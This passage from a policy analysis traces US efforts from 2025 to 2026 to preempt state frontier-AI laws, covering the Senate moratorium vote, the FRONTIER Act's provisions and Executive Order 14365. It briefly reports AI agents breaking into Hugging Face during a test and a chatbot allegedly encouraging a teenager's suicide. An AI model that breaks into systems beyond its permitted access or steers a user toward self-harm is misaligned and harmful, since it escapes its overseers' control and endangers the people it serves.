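Cruz knew he had lost. He suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, according to Axios. Voting began at 4:09 a.m. on July 1 and ended 15 minutes later. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the bill as a whole, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

Cruz voted to remove his own provision, so a yes vote is poor evidence of what a senator thought about state AI laws. Of the 52 Republicans who voted yes, four had objected early and a fifth was Collins. The other 47, including Cruz, must have had other reasons. Some, like Cornyn, had doubts of their own. For the rest, the result was certain once Blackburn left the deal, and voting to keep the moratorium would only have annoyed their state's governor. Republican leaders also wanted to finish the bill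 by July 4.

Still, senators do sometimes vote for measures they expect to fail. About an hour earlier, 21 Republicans had backed an amendment to end credits for wind and solar power, which lost 21 to 79. If a similar group had cared strongly about the moratorium, it could have recorded its support with little risk to the bill. The vote overstates how many senators opposed the moratorium, but it suggests that very few wanted to defend it in public.

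Not all of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium opposed preemption itself. Sen. Marsha Blackburn said in her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) that Congress could not block the states "until" it had passed its own preemptive laws on children's safety and privacy. Cantwell welcomed the result partly because it would let senators work together on a federal framework. The ban they rejected would have put nothing in the place of state law, and a proposal that included federal rules might have divided them.

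### How little of the debate concerned frontier models

Most opponents were defending laws that had nothing to do with the most capable models. Blackburn was concerned about children, artists and the treatment of conservatives online. The governors and Paul objected on states' rights grounds, and Cantwell and many state officials also cited the threat to broadband money. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to lawmakers. One was Megan Garcia, who had sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

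*Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, a release from the Democratic side of the Senate Commerce Committee, lists many laws and bills at risk. They cover election deepfakes, rent-setting software, privacy, discrimination by automated systems, and robocalls, with robocall laws dating back to one that Arkansas passed in 1981. The list includes no law on catastrophic risk, partly because no state had one in force. But it does include bills that had not been enacted, such as a New York bill about chatbots and suicide, and it omits the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had passed less than three weeks earlier.

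Groups worried about advanced AI also campaigned against the moratorium. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, paid for advertisements reminding conservatives that some of their leaders, including Cruz, had once warned about superhuman AI "going rogue". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had urged House members to revive parts of SB 1047 after Newsom's veto, lobbied against the moratorium, but its spokesman talked to The Texas Tribune about jobs and online safety. These were sensible choices for groups that needed Republican votes, but they make it hard to tell how much the fear of catastrophe contributed to the result. There is no public evidence that it decided any vote.

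Frontier bills were more prominent in the case for the moratorium. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Cruz said California had passed a bill that would have had "a crippling effect on American AI", but that it was fortunately too left-wing even for Newsom to sign. He also attacked Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems.

The compromise shows how vulnerable the frontier bills were to preemption. It made concessions to parents and musicians but none to people worried about catastrophic risk, because the senator whose vote Cruz needed had not asked for any. If it had become law, California would have had to refuse the new money to enforce SB 53 before the summer of 2030. Even that might not have been enough if Cantwell was right about the Commerce Department. The rules on frontier models that Newsom, Hochul and Pritzker later signed survived partly because of a dispute over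 country music and rural broadband.

The House accepted the Senate's version of the bill, which left out the moratorium, by 218 votes to 214 on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day. Brett Guthrie, whose House committee had first approved the ban, said he would keep working toward "state preemption in the end". Supporters tried again within months through the annual defense bill.

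## Why Congress has not passed a preemption law since

Less than five months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, Republican leaders tried to put a similar ban into the annual defense bill. They gave up in December 2025 without a vote. In 2026 supporters of preemption proposed federal duties for frontier developers in exchange for limits on state law. The proposal won over some Democrats and safety advocates, but no such bill had passed either chamber by early December 2026.

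### The 2025 defense bill

On November 17, 2025, news broke that House Republican leaders were considering attaching preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), according to Alvarez (2025), *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a Center for American Progress paper that opposes preemption. Like the moratorium, the revived proposal would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana advocated for it in Congress. White House AI adviser David Sacks also supported it, as did what Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) called a powerful coalition of tech companies. Trump endorsed it on November 18, writing on his social media platform, "Put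 it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," and arguing that China would otherwise catch up with the United States.

Opponents had used an amendment to strike the moratorium from the reconciliation bill. The defense bill made that harder, because by late November the House and Senate Armed Services Committees were negotiating its final text, which members normally vote on as a whole.

The negotiators had a reason to leave the ban out, though, because Republicans were seven votes short of ending debate in the Senate and a clause that united Democrats could have blocked the whole bill. Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors fiercely opposed adding the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). The ban's supporters also had no public text, so a senator who worried about a home-state law, as Blackburn had that summer, had no wording to check.

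On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit" and that he was still looking for other places. The preemption clause never entered a text that members could vote on, so none had to take a public position on it. The negotiations were private, and it is unclear whether the committees refused the clause or Scalise withdrew it after counting votes. Dropping it early spared Republicans a second lopsided vote. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws nine days later, but supporters of preemption still needed a bill.

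### Federal duties in exchange for preemption

On March 20, 2026, the White House published recommendations asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This went further than the moratorium, which had offered no federal rules, although "minimally burdensome" suggested that the standard would place few demands on developers. Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) head Matt Schruers welcomed the recommendations but warned that an "overly restrictive approach" could face challenges in court.

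Blackburn published her own draft the same month. She called for "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This was consistent with her vote in July 2025, when she asked for federal rules first. Her draft would have required large frontier developers to write protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The same section would have preempted state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to a summary from her office.

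Unlike her 2025 compromise with Cruz, the draft offered something in return for overriding state frontier laws. But it also contained a general duty of care for AI developers, safeguards for minors, and a repeal of Section 230, the law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Biometric Update expected the repeal to be among the most consequential parts of the package. Each measure would have brought its own opponents, all of whom could have voted against the bill.

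Federal duties became easier to propose after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws, and he describes a remarkable shift after the announcement.

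### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte (R-California), Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but left states free to regulate how people use and deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

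In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that they would have needed an audit every six months. A company that broke the safety rules could have owed up to $1 million a day. The draft created no licensing system, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* pointed out that it relied on private auditors and gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release.

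Trahan presented the draft as an extension of state law. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would "elevate" the leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to nationwide standards. Her office also said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call noted that the draft made no legal distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. Trahan's description was fair for the main duties, since developers would still have had to publish frameworks and pay for audits, but states would have lost the power to add to those duties. Her office also listed two California laws that the draft would preempt in whole or part: AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942, which covers watermarks.

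Safety groups objected to this loss of state power. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor into a federal ceiling and called preemption a "generational mistake". He said states had held tech companies accountable over the past two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

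Labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times. These groups had reason to worry about where the line between developing and deploying a model would fall. For instance, a state might require a chatbot company to train its model not to encourage self-harm. The company could argue that this rule governs development, while the state could argue that it governs a product sold to children. If a court agreed with the company, the state could not enforce the rule for three years. Some critics told Roll Call that the preemption would reach further than its sponsors claimed.

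Opposition also came from the right and from industry. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labor had all opposed the draft, and that Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, considered it a "non-starter". Adding federal duties to preemption therefore lost the sponsors some support among opponents of regulation before it had gained them much among advocates.

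Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that it would do more harm than good as written. The article's subtitle shows that he wanted Congress to fix the draft, which meant the sponsors had critics they could bargain with.

The three-year limit would have helped the states because they would have regained their powers when it ran out unless Congress acted. The companies would have needed 60 votes in the Senate to renew the ceiling, whereas under a permanent ceiling the states' allies would need 60 votes to remove it. The sponsors dropped the limit from their next bill.

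### What the FRONTIER Act would require of developers

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, on July 23 as H.R. 9925. The bill covers only the frontier part of the larger draft, and it is stricter for developers and narrower in its effect on states. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called it the most promising proposal to date for governing frontier AI. He liked that it did not write technical standards into law, because they would go out of date.

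The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and then sorts developers by size:

| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also a safety framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
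| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The spending test partly closes the gap left by the revenue tests in the state laws. A startup that spends billions on training but has modest revenue would now count as large, though one with almost no revenue would still be exempt from the framework and audit requirements, however much it spent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, also notes that the deadline for incident reports fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours.

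Unlike the auditors in Illinois, a verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. This could be a weak test, because a company can point to very large expected benefits from almost any general model. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers and could revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turned out to be unsafe.

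The bill would also have let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that the activity posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Violators would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. No state has enacted a rule against training dangerous models.

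Developers would get some protection in return. Federal officials, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency power. After the June export controls on two Anthropic models, companies had good reason to want a fixed procedure with hearings and deadlines.

### Section 9(b) and the laws it leaves alone

Section 9(b) would stop states and local governments from adopting or enforcing any rule that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, a sponsor, describes the clause as aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

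Section 9(c) contains the savings clauses, which list the state laws that would survive. States could enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. They could regulate the people and businesses that use or deploy AI, for example through consumer protection, civil rights and privacy law, as long as they put no duties on developers about how to develop, train, evaluate or release models. They could protect minors from harms such as sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, and they could set rules for their own agencies' use of AI. Applied to particular state rules, Section 9 would work as follows:

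| State rule | Under H.R. 9925 as introduced |
|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks (SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315) | Barred |
| Yearly third-party audits (SB 315) | Barred |
| Incident reports to state agencies (all three laws) | Barred |
| Training-data summaries (AB 2013) | Allowed, unless they concern catastrophic risk |
| Negligence and fraud law | Allowed |
| Limits on employers' use of AI in hiring | Allowed |
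| Protection of children from chatbots | Allowed |
| Whistleblower protection (SB 53, SB 315) | Not mentioned; probably allowed |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models (SB 1047, original RAISE Act) | Not mentioned; unsettled |

The last row is the strangest result because Section 9(b) does not mention a duty to keep a dangerous model off the market. It covers what developers must disclose, who must check their work and which incidents they must report. On its face, the bill would override the mild laws that governors signed but let a state pass the kind of rule that Newsom vetoed and Hochul negotiated away. Developers would surely argue in court that such a rule conflicts with the federal emergency power. They could add that the savings clause for laws on the use of models does not protect rules on their release. The state would answer that Congress could have included such rules in its list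 of preempted subjects but did not.

The word "new" is also likely to cause litigation. It could mean duties that go beyond the federal ones, or duties that a state adopts after the bill becomes law. Under the second meaning, SB 53 and its counterparts would survive, contrary to the sponsors' intent. A court might consult the sponsors' summary, but the summary is not part of the law.

The ban on state incident reporting applies to "an AI model" regardless of size, but the federal reporting duty covers only frontier developers. A state therefore could not require the developer of a small, specialized biological model to report the theft of its weights, and no federal rule would require a report either. Newsom's veto message had warned about models of that kind. The Under Secretary could not extend the federal duty to these developers, because the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds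 but not lower them.

Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would normally take effect when the president signed the bill, but large developers would have up to a year to publish frameworks and arrange audits. California could therefore be unable to enforce SB 53's framework rule for most of a year before the federal rule replaced it.

A provision outside Section 9 would also restrict the states. It would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits under both state and federal law if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. The only exception would be willful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few firms might want the work, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the main risk to a careless verifier would be losing its license.

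States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the safety reports and could sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day, although a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold. Attorneys general could enforce only the rules written by the Under Secretary, whom the commerce secretary appoints, so an administration that disliked the law could limit the states by writing weak rules.

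### Who changed sides

The narrower preemption won over some critics of the June draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the draft but backed the new bill because it left intact state authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement, according to a release from Rep. Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, had also been concerned about the draft. Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its auditing rules and narrower preemption in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced.

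Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still did not support the bill. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had included protection against retaliation. For supporters of states' rights on AI, the July bill's preemption was much narrower but no longer had an expiry date.

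For someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk, the bill was a good trade when it was introduced. Its duties were stricter than those in any of the three state laws and applied nationwide, but the states would have given up the power to respond if the rules proved too weak. Whether the trade is still good in ten years depends on how well Congress and the Commerce Department keep the rules up to date, and Congress's record on technology gives little reason for confidence.

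### The case against a patchwork

The industry's case for preemption is mainly about cost. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

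These figures have little bearing on frontier models, because most of the 131 laws concern other subjects and H.R. 9925 would have left those laws alone. The sponsors were targeting three laws, which are already very similar and apply to a handful of companies. Nobody has shown that complying with all three costs those companies much. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the strictest of the three.

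The better argument for preemption concerns the laws that states might pass next. Michigan's pending bill, for example, would cover models that cost as little as $5 million to train. A dozen states with different thresholds and audit rules could create substantial work for developers without making anyone much safer. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would create "clear rules of the road" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His cosponsor Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that the bill covered only the few companies building the most powerful models and spared startups.

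Supporters also cited federal expertise. Trahan's office argued that the federal government could implement transparency and audit standards better than the states. Obernolte and Trahan also wrote in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government opinion article on the June draft, that a national framework would help the United States shape international standards before other countries did. The federal government knows more about weapons and cyberattacks than any state agency, which is a good reason for federal rules. It is a weaker reason for forbidding stricter state rules, since a state can adopt the federal tests and add to them.

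Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising the bill on July 28, and CCIA was not among them. Its absence proves little, but the bill fell far short of what CCIA wanted, because it would have preempted only a few state laws and added a federal regulator. CCIA also kept fighting state bills one at a time. In May it asked Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

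### The end of the session

H.R. 9925 went to committee in July, about three months before the election. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of its sponsors, wanted the committee to amend and vote on it in September. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that summer, he also wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

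The incident made more members willing to regulate AI but did not produce a law. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported in mid-September that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found a broader willingness to regulate but expected the process to be slow. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus* said the chance of passing safety legislation before the November election might be remote. The committee does not seem to have acted before the election, since the sponsors were still rewriting the bill in late November. Senators were also negotiating their own draft, so even a quick House vote would have left two bills to reconcile.

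The defense bill attracted AI proposals again in 2026, but the disputes that became public were not about preemption. Senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In November, the dispute was over export controls on AI chips. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt 2026), an opinion column by a former Republican congressman, urged Congress to leave such measures out to avoid harming the chip industry. Opponents of riders make the same argument whatever the subject, and it had helped the states the year before.

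### Campaign money and the 2026 elections

AI companies and their critics both spent money on the elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns), started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favored a single national framework. In November 2025 it chose its first target, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Other state legislators then had reason to fear that sponsoring a frontier bill could make them lose a later campaign.

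Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, started a rival network called Public First to support candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to the network's advocacy arm. The industry's political spending was therefore divided, and a candidate attacked by one group of AI investors could hope for help from a leading AI company.

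The effect of this money in Congress is hard to trace, partly because neither the June draft nor H.R. 9925 came to a floor vote. In the week Trahan released the June draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging her "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". She narrowed the preemption in July and replaced it in November. Other groups were asking for the same changes, and nobody outside her office can say how much the advertisements mattered.

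Democrats won a majority in the House for the Congress that begins in January 2027. On November 19, Trahan released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that changed Section 9(b) to floor preemption, which would spare state laws that are more protective than the bill. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast. The wording will matter because courts would need a way to decide whether a state law that differs from the federal one is more protective. On the same day, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act.

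The timing suggests that the election influenced the revision. In July Trahan needed Republican leaders to bring the bill to the House floor, and a ceiling was the main thing she could offer them. Her own party will control the floor from January, and House Democrats rejected a ceiling in June even when it came with new duties for developers.

A floor would address most of the objections from safety groups and states but give the companies little of what they wanted. Trump, who could veto the bill, has asked for one standard instead of 50. Senate Republicans could also block it with 41 votes. They might accept a floor in exchange for something else, such as the limit on the president's power to restrict models. But if they insist on a ceiling and House Democrats refuse, the state laws will remain in force.

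Neither side had much time left in 2026, because H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress on January 3, 2027.

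## What the president can do to state AI laws without Congress

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, nine days after House Republican leaders gave up on putting a ban on state AI laws into the defense bill. An executive order cannot displace a state law, so this one relied on powers that federal officials already had. It directed government lawyers to sue states, the Commerce Department to withhold grants from them, and two regulators to look for ways to preempt their laws. It also directed Trump's advisers to draft the preemption bill that Congress had not passed.

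The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until Congress adopts one, for action against the states' "most onerous and excessive laws". It names only Colorado, because Trump thought the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. The order does not mention frontier models or catastrophic risk, so the danger to laws such as SB 53 depended on how officials interpreted "onerous".

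| Instrument | What it needs to take effect | Who could stop it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | A lawsuit and a court order | Federal judges | In place since January |
| Commerce Department's list of "onerous" laws | Publication | The commerce secretary, by not publishing | Due March 11; apparently unpublished |
| Condition on BEAD money | The list and a policy notice that fits the 2021 broadband law | Federal judges, Congress | No notice on AI laws |
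| Conditions on other grants | A finding by each agency that the law allows them | Federal judges, Congress | No known case of money withheld |
| FCC reporting standard | The list, a formal proceeding and authority from Congress | The commissioners, federal judges | Deadline not triggered |
| FTC policy statement | A final vote, then enforcement cases | The commissioners, federal judges | Proposed July 1 |
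| Preemption bill | Votes in both chambers | Either chamber, or 41 senators | Not passed |

### Lawsuits and the interstate commerce claim

The Justice Department was the only agency to act on time. The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, and *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo to all Justice Department employees, created it on January 9. The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. But judges do not strike down state laws for conflicting with a president's policy, so the task force needs another legal ground in each case. The order suggests that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce and that existing federal regulations preempt others. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) points out that the order also lets the department use any other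 legal theory.

*Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a long process for blocking a state law. The Commerce Department refers the law to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. Even a preliminary injunction must meet a demanding standard. The executive order also lets the task force challenge laws that are not on the Commerce Department's list. Either way, a state can keep enforcing its law until a judge stops it.

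The interstate commerce claim rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule courts have long inferred from Congress's constitutional power over commerce among the states. Under this rule, states may not unduly interfere with that commerce even when Congress has not acted. The order says that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". SB 53 certainly affects people outside California, since people everywhere can read a safety framework that a developer publishes to comply with it.

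The Supreme Court made this argument much harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Most of the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers there bore most of the cost. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule. The Court explained that the doctrine mainly targets protectionism, meaning laws that favor a state's own businesses over out-of-state competitors.

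The three frontier laws are not protectionist, since they apply the same thresholds to every developer and much of the cost of SB 53 falls on California companies. The Justice Department could still use an older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this test too, but only by five votes to four, and six justices made clear that the test survives.

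The burden of a frontier law would be the cost to a few very large companies of writing documents that most of them already write. The benefit would be a lower chance of a catastrophe, which a judge would be reluctant to call small. A legal challenge would be stronger against a state that made developers change the model itself. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a state rule about training would in effect apply nationwide. The Supreme Court has not said that this would be unconstitutional, but SB 1047 would have been easier to attack on this ground than SB 53.

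The claim that existing federal regulations preempt these state laws has even less support, because no federal regulation sets safety duties for frontier models.

Apart from the lawsuit over Colorado's law, the Justice Department's clearest intervention was in a case about sexual images. In July 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota law that bars websites and apps from letting users "nudify" pictures of people with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000. On August 18 the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). It took no side on whether the judge should block the law, but it argued that the law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry. The judge heard the case the next day and promised a quick ruling.

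This case was a surprising choice because the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, and a ban on making fake nude pictures of real people is a popular consumer protection. The filing shows the government will oppose a state law without waiting for the Commerce Department to list it.

### The missing list and the claim about forced disclosure

The order gave the commerce secretary until March 11, 2026 to publish an evaluation of state AI laws and identify the onerous ones. At a minimum, these had to include laws that require models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

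The first category hardly applies to the three frontier laws that governors have signed, because none of them regulates what a model tells its users. The second category could cover all three, because they mostly require publishing and reporting.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Under a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising, courts are lenient when a state requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. They are much stricter when a state makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

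Two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California would help a challenger. The court found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, or make online businesses assess in writing how their products might expose children to harmful material. A safety framework somewhat resembles the second requirement, because a developer has to explain how it judges and limits catastrophic risks. California could reply that a framework describes the company's own practices, that the company decides most of its contents, and that no state interest is stronger than preventing mass deaths. SB 53 would probably survive, but this is the most serious of the order's legal theories for frontier laws.

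The same theory would also restrict the federal government, because the First Amendment binds Congress and federal agencies as well as the states. If California can't make a developer publish its safety practices, the federal reporting standard for AI models that the order asks the FCC to consider would face the same objection.

The Commerce Department missed the March deadline for its list of "onerous" state laws. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that the department had not completed or announced the list or the broadband rules that depend on it. On June 22 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, wrote that both were still missing. The list does not seem to have appeared by early December, so no state law has officially been labeled "onerous", and predictions that Colorado's law would be on the list are unconfirmed.

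The delay may have some advantages for the administration. Until the list is published, legislators have to guess whether their laws are on it. Publishing it could give states a decision to challenge in court, and might embarrass Republican governors whose states regulate AI. But the threat weakens if nothing follows it, and the list was supposed to trigger two of the order's other instruments.

### Conditions on broadband money

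The most valuable of these is the condition on BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz had tried to use in the Senate. The order covers only "non-deployment funds", the money left over after states have paid for new networks. That remainder grew to about $21 billion, half the program's budget, when the Trump administration told states to favor the cheapest technology instead of fiber-optic cable. Divided equally among the 50 states, it would be about $420 million each. States with AI laws on the Commerce list would be ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

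Congress, not the president, has the power to spend federal money and attach conditions to it. An agency can add a condition only if a statute allows it. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officials, because Congress had not authorized that condition.

Even Congress faces limits when it attaches conditions to federal money. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a condition must serve the general welfare, be clear to the states when they accept the money, relate to the purpose of the program, and not require states to violate the Constitution. It cannot be so severe that states have no real choice. In *Dole*, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it ruled that threatening to withhold all of a state's Medicaid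 money, which was more than a tenth of the average state budget, was coercion.

Courts are unlikely to strike down the BEAD condition as coercive, because states can refuse money they have not yet received. The harder question is whether the 2021 broadband law authorizes the condition. That law lists uses for leftover money, such as programs to help people get online, and lets the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, approve others that serve the program's goals. The administration's best argument is that this approval power gives the agency wide discretion, but deciding how a state may use its share is different from denying the share because of an unrelated state law.

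To connect state AI laws to broadband, the order requires the policy notice to explain how a patchwork of these laws threatens broadband projects and "AI applications reliant on high-speed networks". A judge might find this connection weak, since requiring Anthropic to publish its safety practices has no obvious effect on whether a rural home in Illinois gets broadband.

States would also point out that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a BEAD condition on AI laws five months before Trump signed the order. This is a good political argument but a weaker legal one, because rejecting a proposal does not prohibit it. The vote is relevant mainly because it shows that Cruz thought he needed a statute to impose the condition.

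NTIA has not yet tested any of this. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported on March 6 that the agency had postponed its notice so it could review comments and hear again from state broadband officials. Arielle Roth, who runs the agency, told a House subcommittee in June that guidance would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026).

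NTIA's September 3 notice opened a new round of bidding for unserved places and left everything else to "subsequent guidance". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026), that guidance will have to name the states that lose money over their AI laws. NTIA had already approved every state's main spending plan. The California and Illinois plans still needed a further approval from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Those are two of the three states with frontier laws, but Roll Call reported no link between the pending approvals and their AI laws.

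The delay also holds up money for states that have no frontier law. Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, reported at the end of September that six senators had written to Lutnick asking for the guidance. Two of them, Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, are Republicans. Republican senators who want the money for their own states have little reason to welcome a long legal fight over California's share.

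California's response to other BEAD conditions suggests how it might react to one on AI. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the state accepted its broadband grant in November 2026 but disputed conditions the administration had set. California said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and its rules on phone companies that must serve everyone in their area. If a state takes the money and contests the terms, the federal government has to decide whether to take back the grant and defend that decision in court.

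The order also tells every agency to consider conditions on its discretionary grants. A state with a conflicting AI law could still receive the money if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period. Such agreements could be more effective than lawsuits, because a governor or state agency might sign one without asking the legislature that passed the law. The legal question would be the same as for BEAD, and each agency would have to answer it for each program.

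### The FCC and the FTC

The order's most direct threat to frontier laws is a short section on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet services. The FCC must open a proceeding on creating a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, most obviously SB 53 and its counterparts. Apart from the request for a bill, this section is the only part of the order that could lead to new federal duties for developers.

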